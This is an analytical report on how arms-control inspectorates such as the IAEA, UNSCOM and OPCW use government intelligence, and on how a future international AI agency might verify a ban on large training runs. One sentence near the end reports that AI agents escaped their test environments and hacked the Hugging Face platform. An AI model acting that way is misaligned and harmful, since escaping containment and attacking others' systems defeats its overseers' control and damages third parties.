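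OPCW staff collected their own samples and sent them to independent laboratories. On 12 April the organization confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and said it was very pure. It did not say who had made or used the chemical, because Britain had not asked it to investigate that.

Russia continued to deny responsibility. Lavrov said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, which incapacitates people. The OPCW explained that it had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories' work. The OPCW's confirmation narrowed the dispute by making it hard to argue that Britain had fabricated the nerve agent finding. The evidence about who had used the nerve agent still came from British intelligence and police work.

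On 26 March, 17 days before the OPCW's report, more than 20 countries announced that they were expelling over 100 Russian officials. Britain had shared intelligence with its closest partners, and they trusted it enough to act.

Other governments were less certain. On 4 April Russia asked the OPCW's Executive Council to approve a joint investigation with Britain. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against, and 17 abstained. Those 17 might have been the most open to a neutral finding. But the Council did not repeat the vote after the laboratories reported, so there is no direct way to tell whether the finding changed their minds.

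### North Korea without the UN panel

Russia provided a test of what happens when findings can no longer be issued under a neutral name. From 2009, a panel of eight experts reported to the Security Council on violations of its sanctions against North Korea. Each of the five permanent members had one expert on the panel, so Russian and Chinese nationals worked on the same reports as Americans. Like the IAEA, the panel used information from governments as well as its own inquiries.

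On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep it, and China abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Its mandate ended on 30 April, but the sanctions remained in force.

In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. According to the team's first report, from May 2025, North Korea shipped up to nine million rounds of ammunition to Russia in 2024. North Korea called the team illegal.

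The new team has some advantages. Russian and Chinese experts can no longer delay its reports or weaken their wording, and Russia cannot end it with a veto. The team's members can also decide among themselves which intelligence to publish.

But the new team closely resembles the kind of like-minded coalition that Thompson considered uninformative. When the UN panel agreed on a finding, readers knew that experts from countries friendly to North Korea had been able to object. Nobody on the new team has a similar reason to object. The Security Council had also urged every country to cooperate with the panel, whereas a government outside the new team can ignore its questions without defying the United Nations.

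The loss probably matters least in Washington, Tokyo and Seoul, which would have believed the evidence anyway. It matters more in countries where North Korean traders, ships and computer workers operate and where the government does not want to take sides. Researchers could compare how often those governments acted on the panel's findings with how often they act on the new team's, but no one appears to have done so yet.

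## What the practice has cost inspectorates

When inspectors accept intelligence, the accused state may decide that they work for its enemies and shut them out. The best-known case is UNSCOM, the Special Commission that the Security Council set up for Iraq after the Gulf War. Intelligence services at first helped UNSCOM with inspections, but the cooperation eventually led to American eavesdropping on the Iraqi government.

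### From borrowed scanners to hidden antennas

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) traced the change step by step. UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq was hiding its banned weapons. The security forces responsible for hiding them also guarded Saddam Hussein. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening in on one would also hear about the other.

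In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry into Iraq. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then led UNSCOM, approved these "special collection missions" in 1996. According to TIME, inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings, which included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. The decoding took too long for inspectors to catch anyone, but they learned from the recordings how Iraq hid things.

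At this stage UNSCOM's leader, Rolf Ekeus, had authorized the work, and it served the search for weapons. He also told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that it might produce information useful for tracking Hussein.

By the end of 1997 his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, feared that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors carrying the equipment. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic monitors, which sent the signals by satellite to its National Security Agency. It allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the United States passed on only the parts it considered relevant to UNSCOM. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to inspect the raw material. UNSCOM still could not know whether it was getting everything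 it needed.

Newspapers exposed the operation in January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had learned about Hussein's security services through UNSCOM and had used the information to choose targets for air strikes the previous month. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's reply: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" American officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections. They soon confirmed the monitoring but said the information they had kept was of little value against the Iraqi government.

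On 2 March the Post reported a more damaging operation. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the technicians reportedly did this without UNSCOM's knowledge and that it had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it.

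The report relied on unnamed American officials, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied that it had withheld information from UNSCOM. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. It is hard to see how listening to ordinary military traffic would have supported UNSCOM's work.

UNSCOM had already lost its access to Iraq when the scandal broke. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's remaining staff left in December, just before the American and British strikes. But the revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler, who was already under attack in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which Blix led. Iraq let no UNMOVIC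 inspectors in until November 2002, though the Council's disagreement over sanctions also contributed to the delay.

### Blix's one-way street

In a June 2000 interview with Scoblic and Rice, in *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix explained how UNMOVIC would handle intelligence. He wanted a "one-way street", with governments sending information to the inspectors and getting none back. One specialist would receive and assess the information, and only Blix would also have the right to see it. The government that supplied it would decide whether inspectors could use it. "We are not an intelligence organization," Blix said, and he promised to throw out anyone he found also working for another agency.

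UNMOVIC also put its inspectors on United Nations contracts, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, some of them from intelligence services. UNMOVIC used Cyprus as its transit point instead of Bahrain, where UNSCOM teams had often received briefings at an American base before entering Iraq and had reported back to the base afterwards.

Some information still leaks out under such a rule. Blix accepted that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence services what it was interested in, and doing so reveals what inspectors suspect. A government can also use inspectors' findings to test its own informants, a complaint Berdennikov made about the IAEA. An inspectorate could avoid this only by ignoring tips or keeping its findings secret.

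The Institute for Science and International Security thought some senior inspectors were going too far. It called cutting off all information from inspectors to governments "shortsighted" and argued that a controlled exchange was different from spying. It believed such exchanges had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. Intelligence analysts can send better leads if they know what inspectors found at the previous site.

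But the scanner missions also began as a controlled exchange that UNSCOM's leader had approved, and within about two years the United States was running them. An inspected state cannot check how strictly an inspectorate controls what it shares, so a simple ban on sharing is easier to defend. The ban also did not stop American and British agencies from naming sites for UNMOVIC to search in 2002 and 2003.

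### Iran closes its bombed sites

The IAEA had no scandal like UNSCOM's, but it can no longer monitor most of Iran's nuclear programme. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The United States attacked three sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

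On 2 July, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law set conditions for resuming cooperation, including security for Iran's nuclear sites and scientists and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. RUSI observed that it was unclear who was supposed to give Iran these assurances. The IAEA could not have guaranteed that nobody would attack Iran.

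In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo and agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by 19 November. The next day the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation. But according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, so there may have been little cooperation under the agreement to disrupt.

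In early 2026, commercial satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the complex. Iran refused, saying that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Since then it has inspected only the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

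Inspectors normally maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is. Once the record breaks, they have to find and measure the material again. The IAEA estimates that when the first attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the agency's usual measure, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 monthly checks.

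Inspectors have also never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections of the bombed sites were "going to happen" and cited a framework deal between the United States and Iran, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Tehran said it had made no such agreement, and the inspectors did not get in.

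By then the Board had put off reporting Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council five times. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that the delays had given Iran time to change course but had not improved its cooperation. The Board made the report on 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The majority was larger than for the original finding, but Russia and China can veto any serious action by the Council.

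The two sides were no closer in November. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November and quoted Grossi's view that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect.

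### The charge against Grossi

Iran has also justified refusing access by claiming that the IAEA would pass classified information to the countries that attacked Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. In an interview with the Russian broadcaster RT in early November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them", according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* adds that he called this an abuse of an international organization's powers.

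Neither news agency reports that Eslami offered any evidence. He did not identify the information, the recipient or the date. Prensa Latina reported that the IAEA had not immediately responded. The IAEA's safeguards agreements generally require it to keep what states tell it confidential.

Iran put its concern more carefully in a letter asking the IAEA to prevent anyone from disclosing or exploiting information about its nuclear programme. The letter mentioned an American reward of up to $20 million for such information. The reward shows that Washington is trying to buy secrets about the programme, but it is not evidence that Grossi supplies them.

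He also probably had little to tell Iran's enemies recently about the bombed sites, because his inspectors have not entered them since June 2025. The charge is more plausible for the period before the first attacks, when inspectors knew the enrichment plants well. But the IAEA regularly described those plants and their uranium stocks in reports to the Board, on which the United States sits. An attacker could have learned a good deal from these reports without any secret help.

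UNSCOM's history makes the suspicion hard to dispel completely. If its leaders told the truth about the hidden antennas, an inspectorate can be used for spying without its chief's knowledge. So a denial from Grossi would not rule out an infiltrator on his staff. But Iran would need some evidence of one before other governments had reason to believe it.

The accusation has also put Grossi in personal danger. Later in November, after he called on Tehran to cooperate, Mohammad Reza Naghdi, an adviser to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, warned that Grossi would get what he deserved, according to eju.tv's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026). There had been similar threats before. In 2025 a group of countries told the Board that threats against the Director General or his staff were "entirely unacceptable", in a statement published by the Australian Permanent Mission to the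 United Nations, Vienna.

### Did the IAEA's reports lead to the attacks?

The timing of its reports looks bad for the IAEA. It sent the Board a highly critical report on 31 May 2025, and Israel attacked on 13 June, a day after the Board's vote. It issued another report on 27 February 2026, and the second war began the next day.

Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official who wants formal rules for intelligence, says it is "not at all accurate" to treat the reports as the basis for the attacks. He was speaking to Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, an interview for the PIR Center, a Russian research group whose advisory board he sits on. Rauf has often criticized the IAEA's use of intelligence, so he had no obvious reason to excuse it.

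The reports support him. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it had no credible indications of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme still under way in Iran, and Israel cited its own intelligence when it attacked. Grossi attended American talks with Iran in Geneva the day before he issued the February 2026 report, which, according to ThePrint, said that a successful outcome to the talks would have a "positive impact" on safeguards. The United States and Israel are very unlikely to have planned a war overnight because of a report that recommended diplomacy.

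Even if a report doesn't cause an attack, it can make the attack easier to justify. RUSI concedes that Iran's complaint about politics has some basis with regard to the Board, because the United States and its European allies proposed the 2025 resolution. It finds the same complaint about the Secretariat unconvincing, because the Secretariat has had concerns for many years, under several Directors General.

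In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing his inspectors, and President Clinton gave that report as his reason when he announced air strikes, according to FAIR, an American group that monitors the press. Rauf is probably right about Iran, but other states have some reason to fear that a critical report could lead to bombing.

### What kept inspectors out

The known disputes over access had different causes, and intelligence was more directly involved in some than in others.

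| Case | What inspectors lost | Immediate cause | Role of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Access to two suspected waste stores | Dispute over a special inspection | American images showed where to look |
| Iraq, 1998 | All UNSCOM access | Iraqi bans, then air strikes | Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying; newspapers later revealed American eavesdropping |
| Iran, 2020 | About seven months at two sites | Iran's refusal to act on intelligence papers | Direct |
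| Iran, 2025–26 | Access to bombed sites and enriched uranium | Israeli and American attacks | Indirect, through Iran's fear of leaks |

Receiving intelligence has mainly led to delays and lost access for inspectors at particular places. North Korea was the most serious case, because the dispute led it to threaten to leave the NPT. But its false plutonium declaration would have caused a confrontation even without the American pictures. Iran did not expel the IAEA when Israel handed over the stolen archive in 2018, but it substantially restricted access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. By then the United States had left the nuclear deal, so the archive is at most a partial explanation.

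Rauf thinks the damage goes deeper. He says governments gave the IAEA tips about secret purchases on condition that it not share the details with the accused state, which he says helped to politicize its work. He also says intelligence "cannot be independently verified" by the IAEA. That claim is too strong, because inspectors found uranium at undeclared Iranian sites.

Information that flows out of an inspectorate, or appears to, can do more harm. UNSCOM lost much of its credibility because a government used it to spy. Iran has shown no proof of a leak from the IAEA, but suspicion alone gives it an argument for keeping inspectors away. A strict one-way rule should make leaks less likely, though it cannot stop a hostile government from alleging them.

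The attacks damaged inspectors' access in Iran more than anything else did. They stopped inspections immediately both times and gave Iran a reason to hide what survived. Shortly after the first attacks, Pezeshkian asked President Emmanuel Macron of France what guarantee Iran had against further bombing if it cooperated. RUSI called the question "entirely reasonable". The second war began eight months after the first attacks and showed that Iran had no such guarantee.

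Iran is nevertheless responsible for much of the delay since then. It has let inspectors into Bushehr, so it can receive them safely in at least one place despite the threat of war. It could also have supplied the required report on its uranium without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel. But an attacker might use an accurate report to choose where to bomb next, so the attacks have made even reporting dangerous from Iran's point of view.

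Better rules for handling intelligence would not have protected the inspectors from these attacks. RUSI notes that Iraq's nuclear sites were under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and again when the United States invaded in 2003. UNMOVIC had its one-way rule by 2003, but its inspectors still had to leave before the invasion. Other states may conclude from Iran's experience that openness to inspectors does not prevent an attack and may help an enemy plan one.

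### Who pays the IAEA

The United States pays about 25 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget, according to Rauf, and makes substantial voluntary contributions. Russia and China pay much less. If Washington withheld its regular share, the other members would have to pay a third more on average to make up the difference. Few Directors General would ignore that risk, even if no American official mentioned it.

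Money can also influence what the IAEA develops. Rauf says much of the momentum for the state-level concept, the inspection-planning approach that Russia attacked, came from the United States, including through projects that American nuclear weapons laboratories funded.

There is little sign that the agency's budget determines its conclusions. The IAEA rejected American claims about Iraq in 2003, and in May 2025 it reported no credible sign of an ongoing structured programme in Iran. But the United States is now the agency's largest contributor, its main supplier of intelligence and one of the countries bombing the sites the agency is supposed to inspect. Iran has reason to distrust that arrangement even without proof of a leak.

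Rauf believes that Amano's reputation for being close to the United States hurt the agency, and that such perceptions are hard to dispel. He credits Grossi with restoring the agency's reputation for technical independence, though Tehran clearly disagrees.

### IAEA papers in Iranian hands

The clearest public evidence of a security failure at the IAEA concerns confidential agency documents that Iran obtained. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2022 that Iran had circulated them among senior officials between 2004 and 2006. The documents were in the archive that Israel stole in 2018. In its May 2025 assessment, the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

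The two accounts may not be independent, since both may draw on the same Israeli material. But the IAEA was unusually well placed to check this claim, because it could compare the papers with its own files. How Iran obtained the papers is not publicly known.

An inspected state that reads such papers can learn what inspectors plan to ask and what they already know. It can then admit only what inspectors are certain to discover and prepare explanations for the rest. A supplier of intelligence has more to fear, because one unusual detail repeated in a paper may be enough to identify an informant. No published account shows that Iran found anyone this way, but the United States gave its July 2005 briefing on the alleged studies during this period.

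Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggested that leaks were rare, but a breach can stay hidden for years. If the reported dates are right, the breach in the Iranian case went unnoticed for more than ten years before the stolen archive exposed it, and governments kept giving the IAEA secrets about Iran during that time.

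## Could an international AI agency receive and check intelligence?

A government that learned of a rival's secret AI project today could not take the information to an international inspectorate, because none exists for AI. Three founders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, proposed one in spring 2023, calling it an "IAEA" for work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of one agency. By late 2026 many more governments wanted some kind of international oversight, but few of their proposals mentioned inspectors.

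### What leaders asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability. They did not mention inspections or intelligence. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors or agreeing on methods that governments would apply themselves.

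The call's proposal for companies is more specific. Companies would have to test models before release, with qualified outside evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. This would help evaluators examine models that developers disclose, but it would not help anyone find secret ones. The IAEA had the same weakness in Iraq before 1991.

By the next day the number of signatory countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because an agency that could not enter their laboratories would miss most frontier development.

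The UN Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to asking for an inspectorate. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Altman proposed secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share new threats and vulnerabilities. These would resemble the IAEA's confidential channel but carry warnings rather than accusations. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI.

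Michael Kratsios, the White House official who spoke for the United States, said such discussions must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide on controls for itself, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. Either position would rule out an agency with a right of entry. The United States and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents that month, but reporting one's own accident is much easier to accept than answering a rival's accusation, and it doesn't require anyone to let inspectors in.

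A week before the Council met, a candidate to succeed Guterres had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework within a year. He also called for "independent, credible oversight" and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN already has Bengio's scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, but neither is an inspectorate. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's work as a report on risks and opportunities, and the dialogue as a meeting of governments,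 academics and campaigners.

### Who would do the checking

Researchers have made more specific proposals than governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor countries' own regulation of frontier AI. National rules could require reports on how data centres are used. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would control the spread of advanced chips. Together these would give the agency something like the IAEA's safeguards declarations, which it could compare with intelligence it received.

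*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' information security and management. The institutes could also pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give them more power than the IAEA Secretariat, which cannot order a country to shut down a reactor.

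AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the most intrusive plan, "whole-lab inspections" for the United States and China. Human auditors would monitor everything the other country's frontier laboratories did. The article argues that this might be fairly easy because most AI companies already keep extensive records of their employees' computer activity. Auditors permanently inside a laboratory would need fewer tips about it, but they would still need tips about undeclared laboratories.

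Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in the online journal Just Security that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China (*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, 2026). In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and "independently" audit. But an audit usually starts with a known developer, so even a good system of audits would need some other way to find hidden projects.

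States could also check each other without an agency. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, compares closing a data centre with dismantling missiles under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. In a two-country treaty like these, each side can use its own intelligence without having to give it to a neutral body. This avoids laundering intelligence through an agency, but other governments would have to decide whether to believe the accuser.

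A treaty could leave the rules for handling tips until later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft agreement on superintelligence, notes that the NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. It includes numbers to make the text more concrete, but warns that they "should still be treated only as guesses". It makes sense to keep technical limits out of a treaty because they will need revision, but leaving out the rules on intelligence would be riskier. The IAEA's Board avoided the word "intelligence" in 1992, and decades later its members were still arguing about what they had agreed to.

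### Is verification possible at all?

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says a comprehensive ban is practically impossible to verify in technical terms. He says advanced work may be secret, and the technology has many users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems. A sceptical paper from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, likewise argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different from that of earlier agreements on technology with both civilian and military uses.

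*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic, even though it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative inventions. They could verify some with existing hardware, but others would require major investment in verification equipment.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kozyulin is right that nobody could track every copy of a finished model, but training a frontier model is a large industrial project. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is physical, so outsiders can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. An agency would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a large training project while it was under way,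 but a poor chance of finding the finished model afterwards.

An AI agency could concentrate on the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model, and on tips about others, because it could not inspect every data centre in the world as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University that studied compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Australia alone has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. The Alva Myrdal Centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

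Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become feasible only after a crisis. A scenario in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also begins after a warning shot. The events of summer 2026 were not serious enough to have that effect. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face, but the United States still rejected global governance at the Security Council two months later.

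### A hypothetical case: the undeclared data centre

The following case is invented, including the treaty and all the numbers. Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have agreed to ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. They must declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips and let an AI agency inspect it. One member, the accuser, then tells the agency that another is training a forbidden model in a secret data centre with 100,000 chips.

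Training means running huge amounts of data through linked chips, which gradually adjust the numbers that determine how the model behaves. These numbers, called weights, are the finished product. The total number of operations is

C = N × s × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, s the operations each chip can perform per second, u the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t the time in seconds. If each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that, 100,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁹ per second. They would reach the limit in about 145 days. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 200 megawatts and use about 690 gigawatt-hours of electricity in that time. The accusation is therefore specific enough to test.

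Suppose one state accuses another and gives the agency a satellite photograph, an intercepted shipping invoice and two pages of a training log that an engineer copied. The log is the most incriminating item and also the most dangerous to share. Perhaps 20 people have seen it, so if the agency repeated one unusual figure from it to the accused state, security officers there might identify the engineer. The log is also the easiest item to forge, since an AI model could write a convincing one in minutes. The agency would do best to use the log to decide what to look for and leave it out of any finding.

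An engineer could also go to the agency directly. The agency would then receive accusations that no government wanted to make, including accusations against a government's own allies. But it would have to protect the engineer without an intelligence service's help.

**Chip sales.** The agency asks manufacturers and dealers for their records and finds that they have delivered 420,000 advanced chips to the accused country. The country's declared data centres contain 310,000, and another 20,000 have been sent abroad or scrapped, which leaves 90,000 unaccounted for. These could reach the limit in about 161 days.

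This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material and has similar weaknesses. The missing chips could be in a warehouse or spread across hundreds of small businesses. Even if the agency accounted for every recorded chip, the state might have smuggled in others or made its own. The method works best if few companies make the chips and the agency can see all their sales.

Commercial satellite pictures show a large building, rows of cooling units and a new electrical substation. Older pictures from the same companies, which the accused state cannot alter, show when construction began. These pictures support the claim that the site is a big data centre, but an ordinary cloud-computing centre would look much the same from above.

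**Power use.** Records from the regional grid operator show that the site used 750 gigawatt-hours in the previous 160 days. On the assumptions above, this is enough for 1.08 × 10²⁷ operations, slightly more than the limit. The records show only that the training was possible, because the same electricity could have run chatbots for millions of customers.

Second-to-second changes in power demand could be more informative. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while the power used to answer customers' requests follows the time of day. The Lowy Institute reports that early results suggest such patterns can help distinguish training from other computing, and it wants researchers to test the method in working data centres. A state that knew about the method could disguise the pattern with batteries or by running pointless calculations,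 and a site with its own gas turbines might not appear in the grid's records.

**Site access.** The agency now has enough to request a visit without mentioning the engineer. If the treaty has a voting rule like the test-ban treaty's, the accused state's allies could block the visit. Inside, inspectors count the chips and compare serial numbers with the sales records. They also examine the cables, because training a large model requires very fast connections among the chips and many other jobs do not. Inspectors can prove that the site exists, that the state did not declare it, and that it could train a forbidden model, but they cannot tell from the hardware what the site has been used for.

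The accused state replies that the centre forecasts the weather and runs a translation service for its ministries. It provides records of jobs that used 450 of the 750 gigawatt-hours, and says that how the rest was used is a military secret.

If the agency can confirm these jobs, the reply is a strong defence. The remaining 300 gigawatt-hours would allow only 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if the chips were twice as efficient as the agency assumed, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁶, still under the limit. The state could have done the rest of the training elsewhere, but the accusation as the agency received it would be wrong. Because the state could have invented the job records, the agency would need confirmation from people outside the site, such as users who received the translations at the time.

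**Training records.** A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training, so that a breakdown does not ruin months of work. Inspectors could take two consecutive copies and the data used between them, repeat that short stretch of training, and check whether the result nearly matches the second copy. A written log is easy to fake, but faking a series of saved copies that would pass this test at randomly chosen points would take almost as much work as the training itself.

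The test shows that the records describe a real training run, but it doesn't rule out other runs. To do that, the agency would have to account for all the electricity and chips. The monitoring that AI Frontiers describes would also help less at a secret site, where managers could switch it off.

| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chips are missing from the state's declarations | Where they are and what they do |
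| Imagery | A large, power-hungry building exists, and roughly since when | Whether it trains models |
| Total electricity | An upper limit on the computing done, given the type of chip | What kind of computing it was |
| Power patterns | Possibly that training took place | Which model; whether someone disguised the pattern |
| Site access | The undeclared site and its capacity | Its past use |
| Saved copies and logs | A particular training run and its size | Other runs; anything deleted |

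If the agency never gets the saved copies and cannot confirm the translation jobs, it can still report that the state broke its duty to declare the site and that the site had the chips, connections and electricity to train a forbidden model. It should not report that the state trained one. The IAEA's Board was similarly careful over North Korea in 1993.

This is a good reason for a treaty to make secrecy itself a violation by requiring states to declare large data centres. The agency could then reach a firm conclusion from physical evidence, whatever had happened to the software. If the treaty banned only certain models, inspectors might never obtain the proof they needed.

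### Looking for the equivalent of uranium

The IAEA's best evidence has often come from particles that stay on walls and floors long after nuclear work ends. Software leaves no comparable residue. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A 100-gigabit connection could send it to another country in under three minutes. If the drives are encrypted, destroying the key makes everything on them unreadable in seconds.

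Even the 12 hours' minimum notice for a chemical weapons challenge inspection would therefore be more than enough to remove the model, but not the hardware. If 72 chips fit in a rack weighing 1.4 tonnes, 100,000 chips would fill almost 1,400 racks weighing about 1,900 tonnes in total. The lorries needed to move them would probably be visible in satellite images. Inspectors who arrived after a clean-up would be likely to find the machines but no trace of what they had been used for.

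The closest substitute for uranium particles is probably evidence that the accused state does not control, such as the grid operator's records, chip makers' accounts, old satellite pictures and customers' memories. The state can wipe its own drives but not an archive in another country. This evidence is less direct than a particle, though, and a grid operator or customer in the accused state may be under its government's control. Records are also useful only if somebody has kept them, so an agreement could require chip makers to keep sales records for many years, starting before anyone has a particular suspicion.

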